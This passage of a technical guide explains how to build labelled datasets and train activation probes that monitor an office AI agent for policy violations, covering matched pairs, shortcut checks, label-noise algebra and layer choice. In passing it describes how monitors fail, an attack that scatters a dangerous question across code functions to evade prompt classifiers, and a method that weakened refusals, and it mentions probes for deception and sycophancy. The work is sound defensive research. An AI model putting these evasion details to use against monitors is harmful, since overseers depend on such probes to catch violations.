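In the repaired set, neither feature alone is enough to predict the label, but a simple probe can still learn the combination if the activations represent both. Suppose each feature has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, each weight is 1, and the constant is −1.5. The sum is then 0.5 when both features are present and at most −0.5 otherwise, so the probe gives a probability above 0.5 only for a record that goes outside.

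The dataset also needs permitted runs that contain both a customer record and a message to an outsider, but where the message does not include the record. For example, the agent might summarise a record for an authorised manager and then e-mail a supplier the time of a meeting. If the activations at the second action still contain information about the first, a probe that adds up the two features will wrongly flag the run. Training on such runs should encourage the probe to detect a record in the message itself.

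### Matched pairs and hard negatives

The most direct repair is to write examples in matched pairs, which share their topic and style but fall on opposite sides of a clause. The paired clauses of the office policy make these fairly easy to write:

| Clause | Prohibited | Permitted | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Summarises a customer's record for a warehouse temp without access | Summarises it for the customer's account manager | The requester's role |
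| X2 | Sends the complaint record to Dana at a supplier | Sends it to Dana in customer service | The destination |
| X3 | Gives Priya editing rights after finding an approval for reading rights | Gives her reading rights after finding the same approval | The rights granted |
| X4 | Deletes the log entries for 3 May | Searches the log entries for 3 May | The command |

A little algebra shows why this helps. Imagine that the activation of each example is the sum of a part t, which depends on the topic, and a part c, which appears only when the agent breaks the clause. One simple kind of probe takes the average activation of the prohibited examples and subtracts the average of the permitted ones:

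average(prohibited) − average(permitted) = c + (average t of prohibited − average t of permitted)

In the first office set, the bracket is large because the prohibited examples are about customers and the permitted ones are about meetings, so the probe's direction mixes the violation with the topic. With matched pairs, the two averages of t are equal and only c remains. Real activations may not add up this way. A probe trained by adjusting weights doesn't subtract averages, but matched pairs help it for a similar reason, because a topic that appears equally often on both sides doesn't predict the label.

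Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, matched their honest and deceptive examples about as closely as possible. To train a probe for deception, they cut the last five words from each of 306 true facts. The model processed each unfinished fact twice, once after an instruction that called it an honest assistant and once after one that called it a deceptive assistant. Because the instruction contains the label, they trained the probe only on activations from the unfinished fact, which made up 7 of the 56 tokens in one of their examples.

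The same method suits X3. An agent can issue an identical command to widen Priya's access in two runs, once after a lookup that found an approval and once after a lookup that found nothing. Recording only the command's activations prevents the probe from reading the words "no approval found" directly. The probe can still pick up traces of those words, because a language model mixes information from earlier tokens into later activations. Without that mixing, the probe couldn't tell the two commands apart.

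Pairs can create new shortcuts. If every X2 pair contrasts a supplier with the customer service team, the probe can learn to detect suppliers rather than violations, and will then flag the agent for ordering paper. Including permitted messages to suppliers and prohibited messages to other outside recipients, such as an employee's private account, fixes this.

Hard negatives, which are permitted examples that closely resemble prohibited ones, are worth including even without an exact prohibited counterpart. For the office agent, these might include an e-mail to a supplier that explains the company's rule on customer records, a training exercise about a data leak, or a run in which the agent declines a user's request to delete log entries. Each uses most of the words that would appear in a violation.

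Bajwa and Poesio wanted a probe to detect sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In 29% of their negative examples, the user was right and the model agreed. These examples are worded like sycophancy, so a probe that has learned only to detect agreement misclassifies them.

### Removing the examples that are too easy

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for examples for their dataset of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, it relied too heavily on particular words to show what was at stake. They switched to first generating pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, while varying the subject, the people involved and the possible consequences. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the language, tone, style and approximate length the same within each pair.

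The result was about 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi. Probes trained on one language, tone, length or style also worked well on the others, so the probes don't seem to use those features as shortcuts.

But the pairs were much less closely matched than the ones in the office table. In one, the high-stakes message asks how a coastal community can stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and the low-stakes message asks how a teacher can revive interest in a school composting project. Both are anxious questions about the environment, but they differ in far more than the stakes, so a probe could separate them by detecting the topic of pollution.

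The researchers then filtered the data in two ways. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and they removed messages with middling ratings (4 to 7) or low confidence. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It was 88.9% accurate on the training data. The strongest predictors of high stakes included "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency", while predictors of low stakes included "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers". "Whiskers" presumably came from the messages about pets, though such messages can also be high-stakes.

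The paper describes the second filter as removing the messages that contained the most misleading words. In a shorter online account, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe it as removing the bag-of-words classifier's most confident predictions. The difference matters because removing every message with the word "emergency" also removes the low-stakes ones, which would teach a probe not to rely on that word. It is better to remove only the messages that the bag-of-words classifier classifies both confidently and correctly.

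Despite the filter, the finished probe still relied on some keywords. It scored a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once the researchers deleted "emergency". The phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. A filter can only weaken a shortcut by removing examples, so if few low-stakes messages mention emergencies, a developer has to write more of them.

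The probe had nevertheless learned more than vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues trained a second word-based classifier on the synthetic data and tested it on conversations from outside sources, where it did far worse than the probe. The probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 on synthetic test data to about 0.916 on the outside data. Shortcuts may explain part of that fall, but the outside conversations also differed in length, subject and number of turns. A few real, labelled examples from the kind of data the probe would be used on recovered much of the loss. Its average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 examples and passed 0.97 with 256.

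The first filter removes messages close to the boundary, such as those rated 5 for stakes, so the probe has few examples to learn from there. The researchers also removed middling cases from the outside test sets, so the 0.916 describes performance on fairly clear examples. For the office agent, it is better to ask the policy's author to rule on an unclear case and then keep the example.

### A test on company policies

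*AASE* (2026), a preprint from Google, comes closest to the office problem. It uses "paired contrastive training", which trains probes on matched pairs to separate the signal of a violation from topic and style. One of its three uses is enforcing company policies, where the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 across three policies.

How impressive this is depends on where the test examples came from. The abstract names a public benchmark for detecting harmful content and one for catching hidden instructions that try to take control of an agent, but none for the company policies. If the same process wrote the training and test pairs, both sets would contain any shortcut it introduced, and a probe that relied on that shortcut would still score close to 1. McKenzie and colleagues' probe also scored above 0.99 on the kind of data it was trained on.

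A small test can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. A probe that misses one violation in ten has a 12% chance of catching all the violations in a test that contains 20. The AUROC figures are good evidence that the activations contain information about the policies, but to show that the probes would work in a company, the test would need examples written by people who had not seen the training pairs or, better still, actions from real use.

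The result for hidden instructions shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false positive rate. The probes caught 100% of the 262 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark on all seven models, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 1.00. When a threshold catches every attack, each harmless example below it scores lower than every attack, so the AUROC is at least the share of harmless examples below the threshold. With an AUROC of 0.88, that share is at most 88%, so the probe on the weakest model must have flagged at least 12% of the harmless examples, assuming both figures come from the same test. *AASE* may do much better on its company policies, but its abstract gives no false positive rate for them.

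### Checks to run before trusting a dataset

The simplest check for shortcuts is a words-only baseline, which needs no special tools. The developer sets aside a fifth of the examples, keeping both members of each pair together, trains a bag-of-words classifier on the rest, and compares its AUROC on the held-out examples with the probe's. If the bag-of-words classifier reaches 0.97 and the probe reaches 0.98, the result isn't evidence that the probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary.

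The word counter can score high for legitimate reasons. Deleting a log entry requires a delete command, so a probe for X4 may reasonably respond to that command. The developer should check whether each of the words with the largest weights is related to the clause, like "delete", or incidental, like "Friday". Adding the text's length and language to the word counts will catch some shortcuts that word counts alone would not.

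Some pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "Copy the record from the customer database to the supplier's portal" and "Copy the record from the supplier's portal to the customer database." Only the first breaks X2. A bag-of-words classifier must give both the same score, so if the probe scores the first clearly higher, it is using something other than the words alone.

The second check uses held-out pairs that differ in one fact. It is tempting to count only how often the prohibited member gets the higher score, but that can hide a serious problem. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

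| Pair | Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Invoices | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Meeting notes | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The probe ranks all three pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 doesn't separate any of them. At that threshold, the probe flags both actions in the first two pairs and neither in the third. The topic affects the score far more than the violation does. The developer should therefore also count the pairs in which the prohibited action scores above the threshold they plan to use in deployment and the permitted action scores below it.

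Negation makes a good third check. Bajwa and Poesio cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that earlier probes for whether a statement is true failed on changes as simple as adding a "not". For a probe that screens requests to the office agent, the developer could compare "Delete the log entries for 3 May" with "Do not delete the log entries for 3 May". The second should score much lower. The test also needs requests such as "Do not leave any log entries for 3 May", which asks for a deletion. Without them, a probe could pass by giving a low score to any request that contains "not".

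When a probe fails one of these checks, developers usually write more examples of the kind it got wrong and retrain it. They then need new test pairs, written separately, because a probe trained on the old pairs may pass them without having learned the clause.

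## Labelling the examples and measuring label errors

The office company now has 10,000 example actions and needs a label for each. It can keep the label implied by the instruction that generated the example, have a language model compare the action with the clause, ask an expert, or use the score of an existing classifier. All of these methods produce some wrong labels. Some errors barely affect a probe, while others make it learn a different policy from the one the company wrote.

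### Where labels come from

When a developer asks a language model for an action that breaks X2, the developer can label the result "prohibited" without anyone reading it. The label is wrong whenever the model fails to follow the instruction. Developers can filter out refusals, but examples that are too mild are harder to spot. Wu and Wei had Claude rewrite harmful requests from public datasets and write a harmless twin for each. A later check, which judged every text on its own, flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs. The flags don't prove that any labels are wrong, but they cast doubt on up to about 5% of the "harmful" labels.

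Software can sometimes look up the label. Wu and Wei built a dataset of true and false statements by taking facts from a public database and swapping in wrong answers to make the false ones, so no person or model had to judge a sentence. They used only kinds of fact that nearly always have a single right answer, such as where someone was buried, because otherwise the swapped answer might also be true. X3 suits this approach because it depends on whether the approval system holds an approval, which a program can check.

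Most clauses need a judge. If the judge is a language model, its prompt determines what the label means. McKenzie and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to judge whether a situation was high-stakes and to use its "prior knowledge". They didn't define "high-stakes" in the prompt, so the labels reflect GPT-4o's interpretation of the term.

That may be good enough for a loose concept, but a judge for X2 needs the full text of the clause and any fact that decides the label, such as who owns the destination address. It should not receive the instruction that generated the example, because it might repeat the intended label. It also helps to use a different model from the generator, since a single model could misread the clause the same way when writing and judging.

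Experts are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for questions other labellers can't answer. For example, a chemist can judge whether a purification method is specific enough to help someone make a weapon, and the office company's data-protection officer can judge whether a summary would let a reader identify a customer. Expert labels are most useful in the test set and in disputed cases.

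Large datasets often combine labels from several sources. In Wu and Wei's policy-violation data, the labels for about 593,000 rows come from a majority vote of human annotators, 686,000 from the original dataset's categories, and 80,000 from a jury of language models. Most of the rest come from other human annotation. For the rows with votes, the researchers counted a clause as broken if most annotators had ticked it and as not broken only if none had. They didn't use a clause if only a minority had ticked it. This avoids many wrong labels, but it also removes hard cases.

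Wu and Wei fitted a formula that predicts a probe's error from the model's size, and it fitted this dataset worst. The probes' errors differed from the formula's predictions by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five datasets. The researchers suspect that noisier labels are the cause, but they didn't test this. They stored the source of each label with its row, which would let someone else test it.

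### Soft labels and hard labels

A hard label is 0 or 1. A soft label is a probability between them, such as 0.7. With a soft label q, the training penalty for a score p becomes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. Now suppose the dataset instead contains ten nearly identical rows, of which seven have the hard label "prohibited" and three have "permitted". Their average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), exactly the same as for a soft label of 0.7. With enough similar rows, both kinds of label therefore push the probe towards the same score. A soft label just packs into one row what hard labels need several rows to express.

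Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 using soft labels from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. They mention in a footnote that hard labels from their synthetic pipeline led to similar performance, but they give no figures. Going by the algebra, one reason may be that they had plenty of data, since they used only about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more didn't help. Another possible reason is that the classifier was presumably trained on data from the same pipeline, in which case both sets of labels could contain the same mistakes. The result is encouraging for developers who have only hard labels, but it doesn't show that either kind of label is accurate.

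Soft labels could still matter in a small dataset, and they can also show which rows to check first. If a classifier gives 0.5 to an action that may have deleted a log entry, the developer should find out whether it did rather than train on 0.5.

### What the agreement figures measure

McKenzie and colleagues report in their online summary that individual annotators agreed with the GPT-4o labels 86.7% of the time, and that two annotators agreed with each other 77.6% of the time. According to the paper, the annotators were the researchers themselves. They took 20 examples from each of their six outside test sets, and two of them scored each example from 1 to 10. They then converted the scores to "high" or "low" by splitting the scale at 5. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because nobody established the right answers.

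The examples were also easier than average, since the test sets contained no middling cases. And some agreement happens by chance. Half of each test set was high-stakes, so someone who tossed a coin would match GPT-4o about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.867 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.73, for people and GPT-4o. It gives about 0.55 for two people, if each also chose "high" half the time.

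The agreement rates are consistent with GPT-4o judging stakes better than people do, but they don't establish it. Suppose GPT-4o's labels were all correct and each person independently got 13.3% wrong. Two people would then agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.867² + 0.133², or 76.9% of the time, close to the reported 77.6%. But the rates would be the same if GPT-4o and the researchers shared a mistaken idea of what counts as high-stakes, because they measure only agreement. The sample is also small, with margins of error of about 9 percentage points for the 13.3% figure and 14 for the 77.6% figure.

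Agreement was below average on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Two people agreed only 58.3% of the time, a kappa of about 0.17. Many of the prompts require cultural background knowledge. The researchers think the fuzzy labels may explain why their probes beat most of the other classifiers on this dataset.

### What the text contains and what the model did

Suppose a user asks the office agent to delete yesterday's log entries and the agent declines. The user asked for something prohibited, but the agent did nothing wrong. This example would be labelled "prohibited" if labels describe the text's content, but "permitted" if they describe the agent's behaviour.

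Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, chose the second kind. They studied ten models that process both images and text, looking for the individual numbers in the activations that cause a model to refuse. They were concerned that a probe trained on harmful and safe content would learn to recognise things like weapons instead of the refusal mechanism. So they labelled each example by the model's response. They searched the response for 17 stock phrases such as "I cannot", and had GPT-4o reread the responses without one to catch subtler refusals. Then they kept only two of the four possible combinations:

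| | Model refused | Model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Kept as a positive example | Discarded |
| Safe request | Discarded | Kept as a negative example |

This only partly solves their problem. In every row they kept, the model refused exactly when the request was harmful, so a probe could still separate the rows by recognising weapons. Testing whether the probe detects refusal or weapons would take the discarded examples, in which the model refused a safe request or answered a harmful one. As a further test, the researchers replaced each candidate number with its average value on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely.

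The discarded harmful requests that the model complied with matter most for a safety classifier, because they include every successful jailbreak. A probe trained to detect refusal would tend to give these requests low scores.

Labels for behaviour also apply only to the model that produced the responses. When Li and colleagues showed models harmful images with a neutral request for instructions, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4%. A developer who switches between such models can keep the content labels but has to collect new responses and label those for behaviour.

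Models seem to represent whether an instruction is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction, and by refusal at the fixed template tokens that follow. Removing those template tokens reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama3-Instruct-8B. The two sets of clusters were not always strongly correlated. In a task designed to distinguish them, pushing activations in the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had opposite effects on the model's replies. A developer who uses the wrong kind of label may therefore get a probe that predicts its labels well but detects the wrong property.

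A developer can isolate content by keeping behaviour constant. In Wu and Wei's jailbreak data, harmful and harmless requests both end with the same refusal, so a classifier can't use the refusal to predict the label. To isolate behaviour, a developer can pair the same request with a permitted action in one example and a prohibited action in another.

Which label to use depends on what the classifier has to catch:

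| The classifier should catch | Label this | A case that could cause confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with chemical weapons | The request | Prohibited even if the model refuses |
| Answers that give such help | The answer | Prohibited if it begins "I can't help" and then gives the method |
| Violations of X1 to X4 | The agent's action | Permitted if the agent declines a request to delete logs |
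| Requests that would lead to a violation of X4 | The request | Prohibited if a user asks for logs to be deleted, whatever the agent does |

None of these labels depends only on whether the model refused. Refusal labels are useful for other purposes, such as finding harmless requests that a model refuses too often.

### How random errors change a score

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 rows are truly prohibited. Let a be the share of prohibited examples labelled as permitted, and b the share of permitted examples labelled as prohibited. With a = 10% and b = 2%, the labels look like this:

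| | Labelled prohibited | Labelled permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly prohibited | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Truly permitted | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

97.2% of all the labels are right, but of the 1,080 rows labelled "prohibited", only 900 (83.3%) are right. That share is much lower when violations are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 rows were truly prohibited, the same error rates would produce about 9 correct "prohibited" labels and 200 wrong ones.

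*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives what a classifier learns from such labels. Let t be the true probability that an example is prohibited. The example can get the label "prohibited" because it is prohibited and the labeller was right, which has probability (1 − a)t, or because it is permitted and the labeller was wrong, which has probability b(1 − t). Adding the two gives

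learned probability = b + (1 − a − b)t

With the company's error rates, this is 0.02 + 0.88t. A classifier that fits the labels perfectly will give a score of 0.90 to an action that is certainly a violation and 0.02 to one that is certainly permitted. A threshold of 0.95 would flag nothing, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.55.

The ranking stays the same, however, as long as a + b is less than 1, because a higher true probability then always gives a higher learned one. When a + b is exactly 1, the labels contain no information, and above 1 the ranking reverses. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing in 2015 that the classifier with the best AUROC on randomly corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper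 on gamma-ray astronomy, adds that every threshold on the noisy scores corresponds to one on the clean scores. The developer still needs clean labels or good estimates of a and b to find the right threshold.

Random label errors are fairly harmless, as the simple probe that subtracts one average activation from another illustrates. Of the rows labelled "prohibited", 83.3% are truly prohibited, compared with 1.1% of the rows labelled "permitted". If the errors are random, the difference between the two averages is 0.833 − 0.011 = 0.822 times what it would be with perfect labels. It points in the same direction but is 18% shorter. With few examples, a shorter difference is harder to distinguish from chance differences between rows, so noisy labels require more data.

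Real labellers make more mistakes on hard cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the ranking can also stay correct under these errors. Suppose a clause has a sharp boundary, and on both sides of it labellers mislabel 30% of nearby cases and 1% of distant ones. Then clearly permitted examples get the label "prohibited" 1% of the time, borderline permitted ones 30%, borderline prohibited ones 70%, and clearly prohibited ones 99%. These percentages rise in the right order. The argument requires labellers to make mistakes equally often on both sides of the boundary, and to be right more often than not.

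### When everyone misreads a clause

Now suppose that labellers make no random mistakes but all believe employees' private accounts count as inside the company. If 100 of the 1,000 prohibited rows involve sending a record to such an account, a is again 10%, but the errors all fall on one kind of action, for which a is 100%. The probe learns the labellers' reading of the clause, so its boundary moves and it classifies sending records to private accounts as permitted. More examples labelled the same way only reinforce the mistake.

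A test set labelled by the same people would hide this. A probe that had learned their misreading perfectly would score 100% recall on that set, although its true recall was 90%. Random labelling errors would instead make the probe look worse than it is.

This kind of error is especially hard to notice with language-model judges, because a single model may apply the same wrong reading to all 10,000 rows. A group of people will probably include someone who reads the clause differently, and the disagreement shows that something is unclear.

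### What a noisy test set can verify

A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 1,000 truly prohibited rows in the first table. Scored on the labels, it would catch 900 of the 1,080 rows labelled "prohibited", a measured recall of 83.3%. It would also flag 100 of the 8,920 rows labelled "permitted", a measured false positive rate of 1.1%.

If the company wants a false positive rate of 0.1%, it can't use this test set to check whether a classifier meets the target. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have a rate eleven times too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that noisy labels cause a similar failure in an established algorithm for keeping one type of error below a limit, and proposes a version that adjusts for the noise.

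To save work, an expert can reread only the rows that the classifier flagged but the labellers marked as permitted, instead of relabelling all 10,000. If a classifier catches every violation and has a true false positive rate of 0.1%, there will be about 109 such rows, and the expert will find that only about 9 are wrong flags. Even then, the test is too small to measure the false positive rate precisely, since 9 wrong flags in 9,000 rows are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.19%. Rereading also can't reveal violations that both the labellers and the classifier missed.

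### Experiments with wrong labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, makes probes more resistant to wrong labels. They trained probes on 113 datasets with between 0% and 50% of the training labels flipped at random, and tested them on unflipped labels. At every noise level, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did at least about as well on average as probes trained on the autoencoder's features.

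*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also uses probes to study sparse autoencoders. Randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 15% of the probes' training labels slightly reduced the correlation the paper measures. This fits the theory, but random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones, and neither experiment tested what happens when labellers consistently misread a rule.

Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many sentences labelled grammatical in CoLA, a dataset for judging English grammar, looked ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes. A probe trained on the original labels matched the majority vote only about as often as those labels did.

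If CoLA's label errors had been random and equally common in both classes, a good probe could have been more accurate than its labels. This is because when a equals b in the formula, a learned probability of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, so the boundary stays in place. The probe was no more accurate than its labels, which suggests that many of the errors followed a pattern that it learned. The probe may also not have been good enough at grammar to benefit.

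The same probe was still useful for finding label errors. Most of the sentences that it marked as ungrammatical but the dataset labelled as grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. A developer can use a first probe to choose which rows to recheck.

Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that noisy validation data is unreliable for choosing the best method, because it contains the same errors as the training data. So it is worth setting aside a small set of expert-labelled rows before training starts.

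### An audit of the labels

To audit X2, the company could have two people label 1,000 rows separately. Each gets the clause and the earlier part of the run, but not the existing label or the other person's answer. Suppose they give these results:

| | Second labeller: prohibited | Second labeller: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: prohibited | 80 | 30 |
| First labeller: permitted | 20 | 870 |

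The two labellers agree on 950 rows, or 95%. The first chose "prohibited" for 11% of the rows and the second for 10%, so they would agree on 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 = 81.2% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or 0.73. Kappa was also 0.73 between the people and GPT-4o in McKenzie and colleagues' study, where raw agreement was only 86.7%. Raw agreement is higher here because most of the rows are obviously permitted. The labellers disagreed on 50 of the 130 rows that at least one of them labelled "prohibited".

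An expert, or the policy's author, then rules on the 50 disputes and records the reason for each. If a labeller made a careless mistake, correcting the row is enough. If the clause was unclear, the author has to rewrite it, and the company has to relabel every row the new wording affects. If the row lacked a deciding fact, such as the owner of an e-mail address, someone has to add it or drop the row. The expert also needs to check some of the rows on which both labellers agreed, because only this step can reveal a shared misreading.

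The next step is to estimate a and b for the existing labels. Suppose the expert checks 200 random rows labelled "prohibited" and finds 33 wrong, then checks 200 labelled "permitted" and finds 2 wrong. These error rates are shares of the labelled groups, so they must be converted into shares of the truly prohibited and truly permitted examples to give a and b. If the full dataset has 1,080 rows labelled "prohibited" and 8,920 labelled "permitted", the rates imply about 178 wrong "prohibited" labels and 89 wrong "permitted" ones. About 991 rows (1,080 − 178 + 89) are therefore truly prohibited, which makes a about 9% and b about 2%.

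The estimate of a depends on just two errors, so it is very uncertain: allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Missed violations are hard to find by random sampling because they are scattered among so many permitted rows. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 0.1% of the "permitted" labels are wrong, the expert would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Checking the rows where a probe or a second judge disagrees with the label will find more errors per hour, but the company can't use the error rate in those rows as an estimate for the whole dataset.

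Finally, the company should keep separate error rates for each clause. An overall a of 10% could come from figures like these:

| Clause | Truly prohibited rows | Labelled permitted by mistake | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% |
| X2 | 250 | 75 | 30.0% |
| X3 | 250 | 12 | 4.8% |
| X4 | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

Three quarters of the errors are in X2, so the average misleadingly suggests that all the labels need some improvement. If most of the 75 errors in X2 involve private accounts, labellers have probably misread the clause, and clarifying the instruction will help more than relabelling under the old one. After changing the instruction, the company has to relabel the affected rows and audit X2 again, because the old error rate will no longer apply.

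## Recording activations and training the probe

After the audit, the office company can run its 10,000 labelled actions through the agent's language model and record the activations. The agent doesn't have to perform the actions again, because a language model computes the activation for a token from only that token and the earlier ones. One pass over the finished text therefore gives the same activations, apart from rounding, as generating it would.

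The text used to record activations has to match what the agent processes in real runs, including the company's standing instructions at the start and the markers between turns. If the company leaves out those instructions, the probe will train on activations that the agent never produces in real runs.

### Which tokens to read

A probe can read the prompt, the reply or both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose prompts because a prompt classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, so the two can share computation, and because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a service handles. Kramár and colleagues screen only prompts too. A prompt classifier also gives its verdict before the model writes anything.

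But some prompts hide the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an attack in which the user scatters the words of a dangerous question across small functions in a program, then tells the model to join them and answer. They found that such attacks often became detectable once the model started to reply, because the reply put the pieces back together. Their probe therefore keeps scoring tokens as the model writes.

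The office policy is about actions, so its probes should read activations at the tokens of the agent's commands. These activations also contain information about earlier steps in the run. The company should stop recording at the last token of the command, because the text that follows may reveal the label. If the e-mail system replies "Message delivered to external recipient", a probe could learn to recognise that reply, which arrives too late to stop the e-mail.

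### Which layer, and which part of it

Kramár and colleagues record activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tried several evenly spaced layers of GPT-4o and got the best results about three quarters of the way through the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that probes worked well right up to the final layer. A developer with a new model should probably try a handful of layers.

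Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoided choosing between layers by joining the activations from every layer into one long list. In a test, about 1.4% of recorded attacks got past this probe, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The disadvantage is the list's size, which would be 188,416 numbers for each token in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

A developer also chooses which activations to record within each layer. A layer first performs an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP step, which processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most probes read this total, but a developer can record either step's output instead.

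*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The metric was a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On conversations about chemical weapons, probes on the MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 12 percentage points for Llama, 6.6 for Qwen and 10.9 for Gemma. On biology, the attention outputs were best for Llama and Gemma and the MLP outputs were best for Qwen, but they beat the residual stream by only 1.5 to 3.6 points.

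The residual stream is therefore a questionable default, though the best alternative depends on the model and the subject. A developer who tries every combination of layer and output across three models needs separate examples to choose among them, because some combination will do well on the final test set by luck.

### One probe or several

The office company could train a separate probe for each of X1 to X4, one probe with four outputs, or a single probe that predicts whether an action breaks any clause.

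For a linear probe, the first two are the same thing. A probe with four outputs has four sets of weights:

p_k = σ(w_k · a + b_k), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here w_k · a is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation a. If training adds up the penalties for the four outputs, each set of weights affects only its own penalty, so it ends up the same as if it had been trained in a separate probe. The outputs influence one another only if they share an intermediate step, as they can in a non-linear probe.

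Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic train a single yes-or-no probe for the whole domain of weapons of mass destruction, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind do the same for cyberattacks. A single probe is sensible when the company responds the same way whichever clause a user breaks. It also learns from all the prohibited examples, and the office company has about 1,000 of these in total but only about 250 for each clause.

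Separate probes still suit the office better, and the extra computation is negligible. The company might want to block a log deletion at once but only query a summary requested by the wrong person, and it can't tell from a single score which of the two has happened. Separate scores also show which clause needs more examples.

If the company trains separate probes, the permitted examples for the X2 probe should include actions that break X3 but not X2. If the X2 probe trains only on X2 violations and entirely harmless actions, it may learn to detect violations in general. False positives also add up across probes, so four probes that each flag 0.1% of permitted actions can together flag as many as 0.4%.

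### How much space the activations take

Suppose a developer has 100,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, and an activation consists of 4,096 numbers that take up two bytes each. One layer then needs

100,000 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 819 GB

and 32 layers need about 26 TB. If the developer stores only the average activation for each exchange, one layer takes 0.8 GB.

Averaging the token activations loses nothing if the probe is linear and the final score is the average of the token scores, because the score of the average activation equals that average. But the average doesn't preserve the individual activations, so a developer who later wants the highest token score has to run the model again.

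Developers disagree about whether to store activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recompute them during training, because moving activations from every layer in and out of storage took far longer than computing them again. They train several versions of a probe at once on each fresh batch. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which lets them try new probe designs quickly and on much smaller machines than the guarded model needs. Kramár and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of layers, since they save activations from only one.

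Prompt length affects storage as much as the number of layers does. Kramár and colleagues test on some prompts of about a million tokens. At 4,096 numbers per activation, one such prompt would take up about 8 GB per layer. Including long prompts in training raised the cost 22-fold, so they train their main probes only on short ones.

The office company could store activations from every layer on an ordinary disk. If its 10,000 commands average 50 tokens, one layer takes about 4 GB and all 32 layers take about 131 GB.

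### One label for a thousand tokens

Most datasets label whole exchanges, but a probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it has to score every token. If each token gets the label of its exchange, the same activations will have opposite labels when a prohibited exchange and a permitted one share a harmless opening.

The average penalty at a shared token is then −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though nothing prohibited has happened yet.

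Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this with two changes. First, they smooth the scores. Let z_t be the probe's weighted sum at token t, before the sigmoid function. They replace it with the average over the last M tokens, where M is 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token can't trigger a flag. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 still average 3.

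Second, they change how much each position counts towards the penalty. Position t gets the weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄_s / τ) over all positions s)

and the penalty for the exchange is

L = sum over t of w_t × (penalty for σ(z̄_t) given the exchange's label)

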